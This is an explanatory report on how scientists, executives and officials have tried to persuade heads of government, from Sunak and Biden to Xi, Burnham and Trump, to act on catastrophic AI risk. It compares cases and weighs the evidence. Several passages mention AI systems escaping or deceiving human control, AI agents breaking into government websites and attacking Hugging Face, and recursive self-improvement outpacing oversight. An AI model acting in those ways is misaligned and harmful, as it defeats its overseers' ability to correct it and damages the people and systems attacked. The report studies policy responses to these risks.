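# Persuading National Leaders of Differing Ideologies to Act on AI Risk: Advocacy Strategies and the Evidence for Them

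## What does it take to move a national leader on AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or human extinction. Since 2023, a loose group of scientists, campaigners, political aides and company executives has tried to persuade presidents and prime ministers to treat it as their responsibility. They have had to make the case to leaders on the left and right whose views on regulation range from support to strong dislike.

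The dangers they have in mind are broadly that people will use AI to design biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure, or that AI systems will escape human control. Nobody knows how likely either is. In September 2026, Axios collected some guesses in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These are personal judgements, and Axios noted that a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside take it as a safety warning.

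Loss of control, the second danger, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss is not permanent. A minister can accept the European definition without believing that AI could cause anything like extinction.

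Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems that can undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a setting that gives them the access they need. Some experts argue that this scenario is implausible because the capabilities will never arrive or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others think extinction is plausible. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

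Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions differ slightly. A scientist who signed the October 2025 public statement against superintelligence research described it in Asia Times as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Suleyman (2025), writing as the head of Microsoft's AI division in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AI that goes far beyond human performance. In Washington the word now has a second meaning. On 29 September 2026, the US president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every sort, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces, is the existing one for artificial intelligence in US law, which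 covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. That would seem to include a route planner. An American official who speaks of Super Intelligence may therefore mean any AI, not specifically AI that outperforms humans.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This gave politicians a statement about extinction that they could cite. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders, signed it, as did Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

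The sentence proposed no law or institution, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, and a politician could quote it without committing to any remedy. Two leaders did so within five months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled the warning in her annual address that September. ANSA (2023) reported that she also called for a global panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, read the sentence out in full on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

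### Why heads of government

Heads of government attract advocates, who could otherwise focus on legislators or AI companies, because the office combines several powers. Presidents and prime ministers can direct ministries without waiting for a new law. They also send the strongest party cue, the signal of a party's position that its supporters use to form their own views. Security agencies answer to them and may be able to check companies' claims about their own models. Sunak argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that AI developers should not mark their own homework. Finally, heads of government can bargain with rival states. Sunak invited China to his AI summit at Bletchley Park even though he expected objections from people who wanted it excluded.

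Research on American presidents gives this some support. According to *The Opportunistic President* (2015), an article in *Legislative Studies Quarterly*, Congress considers over 70% of a president's issue priorities. Considering an issue is far from passing a law, though. The figure may also overstate presidents' influence, because they can choose priorities that Congress was ready to take up anyway. *The Politics of Presidential Agendas* includes such "anticipative reactions" among the theories that explain what presidents propose. Presidential orders also have limited reach. The renaming of AI applies to the executive branch's correspondence, websites and reports, but does not change the statutes.

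### Five outcomes

"Persuading a leader" can mean at least five things: that the leader hears the argument, believes it, puts the issue ahead of other business, acts on it, or takes action that the next government keeps. It is easy to report that a leader has acted on the argument when they have only heard it.

Sunak's speech shows where the chain can break. He had certainly heard the argument, but saying it aloud does not prove that he believed it, and he immediately added that some experts think the danger will never materialise. He believed it enough to say that the consequences would be incredibly serious and that leaders had a duty to act. Yet he also told the public not to lose sleep over it, and his spending is a rough guide to how he ranked it. He had put £100 million into a safety taskforce, against almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computing. AI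 as a whole was a high priority for him that autumn, but he declined "to rush to regulate" and instead announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models.

Sunak's initiatives partly survived his party's loss of power in July 2024. The new government could have closed the institute but kept it. By February 2026 the institute was supplying staff for the report by Bengio and colleagues, which also grew out of Sunak's summit and carries a foreword by one of the new government's ministers. But the institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the fourth meeting in the summit series, in India, was called the "AI Impact Summit", so the word "safety" had been dropped from both names.

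Advocates can also sometimes get a leader to act without first convincing them of the risk. Sunak told his audience that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, and a prime minister who cared only about that might have founded the same institute. But a leader who acted for the investment has little reason to continue if continuing would drive investment away.

### Routes to a leader

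A direct meeting is the most obvious way to persuade a leader and probably the least available. It guarantees a hearing but little else. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders had lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026 to discuss AI risks, and within hours the president signed the order that renamed AI.

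Advisers see the leader far more often than any outsider. They also write the papers and drafts, so an adviser who takes the danger seriously can turn a vague concern into an instruction. As a small example, the order on the name leaves the president's science adviser to propose the legal definition.

Parties and legislatures work more slowly. They can make a subject hard for a leader to avoid, as Senator Bernie Sanders tried to do in September 2026 with a briefing for fellow senators. In a parliamentary system, they can also remove the leader. Voters influence which issues a leader prioritizes more than what he believes. Hindustan Times linked the new name for AI to a public backlash over electricity prices and jobs, which suggests that a leader can respond to voters' unease with something other than a safety policy.

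Businesses and donors have access to leaders that campaigners lack, and company heads have unusual credibility on AI risk because they are warning about their own product. Sunak said one reason to act was that so many of the biggest developers were themselves raising the alarm. But these warnings also invite suspicion. When Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, some people took it for marketing ahead of the company's share sale, Axios reported.

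The remaining way to move a leader is through other leaders. A summit requires a head of government to have a position by a set date, and a rival's presence changes what seems achievable. Sunak proposed an international expert panel six weeks after von der Leyen called for one. Both modelled their proposals on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the two speeches don't show whether one copied the other or both had listened to the same people.

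### Kingdon's three streams

Even a leader who agrees that AI risk needs action has many other issues to handle. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the observation that limited attention and resources keep many problems off government agendas, and that some problems that do get on never lead to policy.

The best-known account of how a problem reaches a government's agenda is in the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace it to an older view of organisations as "organized anarchies", short of time and unclear about their goals. In Kingdon's account, three streams run through government more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas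 and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest groups, parties and whatever else determines which issues a government is politically able to take up.

A policy window occasionally opens, perhaps because of a change of government or a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that puts a problem on the agenda. Someone then has a short time to join the streams. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, energy and money in getting an issue onto the agenda, and they do it by showing that a solution they already favour fits the problem that has everyone's attention. The solution often exists before the window opens, and an advocate who only starts drafting one then will usually be too late.

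Sunak's speech fits the model fairly well. Eminent people had just named a problem, a funded taskforce and a template for an expert panel already existed, and the subject offered Britain a leading political role. Regulation failed at the second stream, policy, because Sunak asked how anyone could write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". On this reading, a draft law that he thought workable would have done more to bring about legislation than another warning about extinction.

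But almost any decision fits the model once it has happened. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, who work with the framework themselves, warn in *Alive and Kicking at 40* against storytelling and confirmation bias, especially in case studies, which make up most applications. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework. About two thirds concerned health, governance or the environment, so its record on new technologies is thin. In its modern form, the central claim is also only that a change of agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes.

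Kingdon wrote about how agendas are set in the United States, not how decisions are made. Later scholars gave the head of government a clearer role. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe "political entrepreneurs", officeholders who are convinced by an idea's promoters and then build a majority for it through concessions, package deals and manipulation. Advocates want a prime minister to play this role. How much a leader can achieve this way depends on the political system. Parties and their policy experts carry more weight in parliamentary countries than in the United States. In an autocracy, officials judge ideas by whether they expect the leader to approve, and the regime tends to respond to problems selectively unless its own survival is at stake. Convincing the leader is closer to the whole task there, but outsiders have fewer ways to do it.

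### What counts as evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether efforts to persuade national leaders work. From strongest to weakest at establishing cause and effect, they are field experiments, survey experiments, polls, case histories and advocates' own reports. The order is nearly reversed if they are ranked by how close they come to an actual head of government.

In a field experiment, researchers randomly give people in their ordinary roles different treatments, such as two versions of a letter to legislators, and compare what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in behaviour can be attributed to the letter. This method needs many subjects, but a country has only one head of government, whose letters go to staff. Field experiments can therefore show that an approach moves other politicians, but we can only guess whether it would also move a head of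 government. The guess is better the more the two jobs have in common.

Survey experiments randomise the wording of a questionnaire and compare the answers. They are good at isolating the effect of framing, which means presenting an issue through one of its aspects, such as security or jobs. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, so these studies can at most measure beliefs and stated priorities. They cannot show what a leader will do when facing an angry party and a budget to pass.

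Polls do not compare treatments. The Center for AI Safety cited one in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future, and a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found 71% in favour of stricter guardrails. Such polls show a leader which position is popular. They do not measure salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with everything else they care about, even though salience determines whether politicians lose their seats over it.

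Case histories are weak evidence of what caused a leader to act, because we can't know whether Sunak would have founded his institute without the 2023 extinction statement. But they are the only studies that include heads of government, and the only ones that cover enough time to observe the fifth outcome. They are more useful when documents establish who knew what and when, and when the leader can be compared with a similar one who heard the same argument and did nothing.

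Advocates' own reports come last. Advocates who attended a meeting know how they got it and what the politician asked, which no experiment records. But they choose which meetings to describe, often have funders to satisfy, and may mistake a politician's courtesy for agreement.

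## Which heads of government have taken up catastrophic AI risk, and what came before?

Leaders who have warned about severe risks from AI and acted on them include a Conservative and a Labour prime minister of Britain, a Democratic US president and the general secretary of China's Communist Party. The president of the European Commission, a Christian Democrat, has done the same, although she does not head a national government. These leaders differ in who brought the issue to them, which danger they talked about and whether their measures outlasted their time in office.

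### Rishi Sunak

Sunak heard from AI company heads early. He and his science secretary, Chloe Smith, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In a joint statement quoted by The National (2023), Sunak and the executives said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

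This was six days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, so the statement can't have introduced Sunak to the idea. It may have made the idea easier to repeat, since in October he quoted the statement and not anything the executives had told him in May.

By October Sunak also had advice from inside government. He published an official analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, a step he called highly unusual. His list of dangers began with chemical and biological weapons, followed by terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and ended with loss of control, which he said was possible "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". Someone who thought superintelligence was science fiction could still accept most of the list. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported complaints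 from experts that he was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm AI was already doing.

His position on regulation seems to have softened over those five months. In May he told the executives that regulation had to be agile and internationally coordinated, but by October he was in no hurry to regulate. The companies had an obvious interest in that outcome, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded him. He may not have needed much persuading, since he was a Conservative who called support for innovation a point of principle.

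The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, opened with Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not commit them to pass any laws.

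The AI Safety Institute was the more durable result. Sunak wanted it to test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks, and he hoped that governments and companies would eventually make sure systems were safe before release. But he had no legal power to demand access to models. The institute relied on what he called "privileged access", which the companies it was supposed to check had granted voluntarily.

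### Joe Biden

Biden's route was longer and involved many more people. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His science advisory council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden questioned technology executives and civil society groups several times, and told one group in San Francisco that June to take as long as they needed. His last review of the order with aides was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting and the Israel-Hamas war.

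Most of the dangers that caught Biden's attention fell short of catastrophe. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. He worried about older people losing money to a caller who sounded like a relative. He also thought government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. He went somewhat further in public, telling the United Nations in September 2023 that people had to govern the technology and not have it "govern us".

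The order covered much graver threats. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. It defined those models to include ones that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Reed mentioned none of these threats when he gave examples of what had alarmed the president. Biden pushed for speed, telling his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that they could not move "at a normal government pace", but aides and agency experts most likely chose which threats to address.

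Reed and Zients are also the main sources for this account. They spoke to reporters while the White House was promoting the order and had good reason to present the president as curious and engaged, so the number of meetings is easier to trust than the description of his state of mind.

The most famous part of the story is that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, with Reed at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he would have found plenty more to worry about in the film. Fortune (2023) then reported that the film "helped inspire" the order, which is a stronger claim than Reed made. Drezner used the episode as an example in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. The dates support him, since Biden held his San Francisco meeting the month before the film opened in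 American cinemas in July 2023. At most, the film gave Biden a vivid picture of a danger his staff were already working on.

Biden's allies shaped the order too. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms such as biased algorithms, and the order included provisions on civil rights, privacy and workers alongside those on dangerous models. These provisions won support from people who cared little about rogue AI. They also gave Biden's Republican successor, Donald Trump, more to dislike, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

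### Xi Jinping

Xi has used much the same language about AI for three years. In October 2023, eight days before Sunak's speech, he launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain always under human control. In Washington in September 2026, he said that China and the United States should keep AI development "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He made the same request to Trump on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi adopted this language before AI agents broke into government websites earlier in 2026, so those incidents can't be its source.

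What he means by human control is less clear. He could mean that AI systems must not escape their operators, which is what Western scientists worry about, or that the state must keep control of a powerful technology. Official texts are often ambiguous on this because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered disasters, food, medicines and biological hazards. The party evidently thinks AI can go badly wrong, though the passage does not mention extinction.

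Some of the scientists with access to Xi take extreme risk seriously. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, wrote with Hinton, Bengio and others in *Science* in 2024 that AI could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Xi sent Yao a letter that June, although the published version was about teaching and talent. In April 2025 another computer scientist, Zheng Nanning, lectured the Politburo on AI. Xi told the same session that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. So researchers could reach him, but the official accounts don't show whether any of them warned him about catastrophe.

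His main international step so far is an agreement to hold talks on AI. Xi and Trump first agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold these talks, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, which ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

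The two official texts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except that the Chinese text uses "AI" and the American text uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China did not quite confirm this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

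The governments differ more over what the talks are for. Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), citing China's foreign ministry, reported that Xi wanted the countries to "jointly prevent abuse and misuse" of AI and to stop putting up barriers against each other. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, so Xi has a commercial reason to prefer cooperation. His government also wants the United Nations to play a central role. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has a narrower focus. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed.

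A channel for incidents could still matter, because if an AI agent broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, the government whose company had built it would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this argument before the November meeting, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the September announcements did not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

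When the leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on safety, while Trump said that AI was almost entirely positive and that he would not allow "globalist" regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The details of the dialogue were still unsettled at that point. It gives the two governments a way to talk but does not restrict what either can build.

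### Andy Burnham and Ursula von der Leyen

Andy Burnham, Britain's Labour prime minister since July 2026, has used stronger language than Sunak did. On 30 November 2026, he warned that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Burnham based his whole case on loss of control, which Sunak had treated as the least likely of the risks he listed. He told a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months.

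Much of Burnham's briefing came from the institute Sunak had founded. Its staff wrote to him that they believed, but were not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that the methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to call Altman. Sunak had met all three men in 2023.

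The letter shows that Sunak's institute gave his successors an expert body inside government that could tell them what it feared, which Sunak had lacked in May 2023. It doesn't show that the institute converted Burnham, a prime minister from the other party, because other events may also have influenced him. A cyberattack hit Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before he spoke, and he said that AI tools had enabled it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September over 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The letter, the attack and the lobbying came within eleven weeks of each other, and nobody outside his office can say how much each influenced him.

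Burnham's measures are substantial but less focused than his warning. He created a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself, which commits his own time and is a fairly strong sign that the issue is a priority. The Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, according to the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced models. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, but his announcement included no British law on how companies develop powerful AI.

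Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. He has asked for AI that people can monitor and interrupt, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on companies, and protection against misuse. The United States is a G20 member, and Trump has rejected international guardrails.

European institutions had already been working on AI legislation for more than two years when Ursula von der Leyen recalled the extinction statement in September 2023. The statement can't have started that work, though it may have affected the outcome. During 2023 negotiators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and those duties led to the code of practice that contains the EU's broad definition of loss of control. It is uncertain how much von der Leyen influenced this, because her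 Commission proposes laws but the European Parliament and national governments decide what they contain.

Emmanuel Macron hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris in February 2025, and Narendra Modi hosted one in India a year later. Bengio and his colleagues published an edition of their scientific report before each summit, so both hosts had access to its warning. Macron still did not make catastrophe the main subject of his meeting, which he called the AI Action Summit and used to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

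### Why Sunak's institute survived and Biden's order did not

Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute. Six months later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Legal protection does little to explain the difference, because neither measure had much of it. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and Labour ministers could have closed the institute almost as easily, since Sunak had set it up inside a ministry without an act of Parliament.

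A better explanation is that Biden's order imposed duties on companies, while Sunak's institute gave the government expertise and required nothing of anyone. The United States offers a rough test of whether this matters, because Biden's administration also founded an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Trump was hostile to Biden's AI policy and cancelled the order, but he kept the testing institute and renamed it. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, as Associated Press reported. One example is weak evidence, and an institute with a small budget can survive without being able to do much.

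Another possible explanation is that Trump wanted less AI policy than he inherited, while Labour wanted more. The 2024 Republican platform committed Trump to repealing the order. Labour campaigned that year on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, which went further than anything Sunak had done. If this explains the difference, the British institute has yet to face the hard test of a government that wants less AI policy than Sunak did.

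Labour had already kept the British institute for seven months when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, so the new name does not explain why the institute survived. It may have helped to protect the institute since then. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, the part of its remit most likely to cause a dispute between parties.

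Repeal also undid less than it seems, because agencies had already had time to write their standards and guidance. Biden's officials had set deadlines of 90 to 365 days for the order's tasks, so the last ones fell due in October 2024, almost three months before Trump revoked it. The main loss was developers' continuing duty to report their safety tests, which was also the part of the order that dealt most directly with catastrophic risk.

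### The cases side by side

| Leader | What they said | Who had reached them | Main threat named | What they did | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, Conservative | Quoted the extinction statement, but told people not to lose sleep | Heads of three AI companies; intelligence agencies | Weapons and crime first, loss of control last | Bletchley summit; AI Safety Institute | Institute, under a new name |
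| Joe Biden, Democrat | People must govern AI | Aides, scientists, executives, civil society groups | Fakes and fraud in his aides' accounts; weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the order | Executive order; a US institute | Order revoked; institute renamed |
| Xi Jinping, Communist | AI must stay under human control | Scientists had access, but their message is unknown | Misuse and loss of control | Global initiative; dialogue with the US | No change of leader yet |
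| Andy Burnham, Labour | The world is near a dangerous tipping point | AI Security Institute; company heads; lawmakers | Self-improving AI | Cabinet committee; funding; G20 proposal | Too early to tell |
| Ursula von der Leyen, Christian Democrat | Recalled the extinction statement | Not documented | Extinction | Called for a global panel; led the Commission during talks on the AI law | Law adopted in 2024 |

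The table cannot show that any of these contacts caused what followed. It includes only leaders who spoke and acted, and leaves out those who heard the same people and did neither. Company heads met Sunak, Biden and Burnham before their decisions, but they also meet many leaders who never mention catastrophe. Finding out whether these meetings make a difference would require a list of all of them, including those after which the leader took no action.

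These statements are also a poor guide to what leaders believe, since leaders can have other reasons to make them. Sunak wanted Britain to be a centre for AI safety, Xi wants fewer American barriers, and Burnham needed a theme for his G20 year.

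## What has moved Donald Trump on AI, and what has not?

Reporters have followed the effort to persuade Donald Trump especially closely, partly because his officials disagree about AI and complain about one another to journalists. During 2026 he cancelled an order on AI security, signed a milder version twelve days later, let a plan for a standards body stall and approved a voluntary agreement with six companies. His advisers became much more worried over those months, but judging by his public statements, Trump did not.

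### Before Mythos

During a campaign stop in Las Vegas in June 2024, Trump met OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer. They showed him an early version of Sora, which generated images and video, and Trump and Brockman used it to depict a golf course on the moon. Trump then asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. According to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, the executives assured him that watermarking and similar techniques could minimise the risk.

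Trump seems to have thought of this danger himself, and it threatened him personally. Biden had also taken notice of fake images of himself. But the executives had come to show off a product, and they responded to Trump's worry by reassuring him.

Trump began his time in office by revoking Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. His vice president, JD Vance, then told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recalled. Trump's AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who wanted little government involvement. Sacks left that job in March 2026 to co-chair a White House technology council, but he could still reach the president by phone.

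### The order Trump would not sign

A new AI model changed the mood among Trump's staff. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that the model, Mythos, was so good at finding unknown software flaws that only trusted partners could have it. A senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light" inside the administration, and aides spent days on round-the-clock calls, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks, and he called in Wall Street leaders to hear their concerns. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross kept in touch with security experts alarmed by the model.

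Some officials, including Vance, suggested using the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used, to make AI companies disclose information, The Straits Times reported. Early drafts of an order would have required companies to share models before release. In May, Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, said future models might go through an approval process "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sacks quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

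By the time a draft was ready to sign, sharing models with the government before release had become voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be (*AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Most of it directed agencies to protect their own systems. Developers could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could give officials up to 90 days of access before releasing it. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement.

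Trump was due to sign the AI safety order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had signalled that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Late the night before the ceremony, he began to object that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. In the morning he phoned Trump without telling White House staff and warned that the reviews would slow American companies in their race with China.

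Trump gave reporters much the same reason that day, saying that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one person as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

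Accounts differ over who else played a part. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also helped talk Trump out of signing. But according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether Musk and Zuckerberg did so before or after he decided.

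Days before the ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures close to his movement urged him to toughen the order by making testing mandatory, to no visible effect. Sacks's call did change policy, but Sacks didn't have to change Trump's mind about AI, because Trump had not been keen on the order in the first place.

### The order he did sign

The call surprised Wiles and Bessent. Both wanted only minimal regulation and a voluntary first look at new models, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which relayed a Politico account. *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that Wiles took charge of a group that wanted to revive the order, and that Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives. On Monday 1 June, Trump discussed a new version with his staff and Sacks, and he signed it the next day.

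The order was nearly identical to the leaked May draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), although reporters have called it slimmed down. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the reviews voluntary when others pushed to make them mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks then publicly praised the order for forbidding licensing (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026), although the draft he had stopped twelve days earlier also forbade it.

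Trump probably signed the order because Wiles and Bessent kept asking and Sacks had stopped objecting. It was a real but small change in policy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has officials decide which models to cover by assessing their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control, would not qualify on those grounds. Bessent had based his case on the threat of cyberattacks, so Trump could approve a measure against them without accepting that AI poses any larger danger.

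Within weeks, the administration treated Anthropic much more harshly than the order would suggest. The Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on the company after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and a consumer version called Fable. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, who first pressed the company to take the models down voluntarily. Afterwards, The Straits Times reported, both Anthropic and OpenAI acted as if the voluntary order were mandatory.

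It is hard to say how much of this was about safety. The Pentagon was already in a bitter contract dispute with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. Adam Thierer, a technology researcher at a libertarian think tank, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in early July. Trump's role in the decision is unclear.

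### Hugging Face and the stalled standards body

Officials had feared what attackers might do with Mythos. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, and officials began to fear models that nobody was controlling, Hindustan Times reported. By then, Wiles, Bessent and others were meeting almost daily. The National Security Agency and the CIA took part in some of their evaluations, and senior health officials sometimes joined when they discussed biological weapons. Several aides were learning about AI as they went and asked people in the industry how it worked.

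Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that AI companies pay for a body to write their safety standards, according to Hindustan Times. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokerage firms. Bessent helped develop a plan of this kind, and a draft order was circulating inside the administration in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

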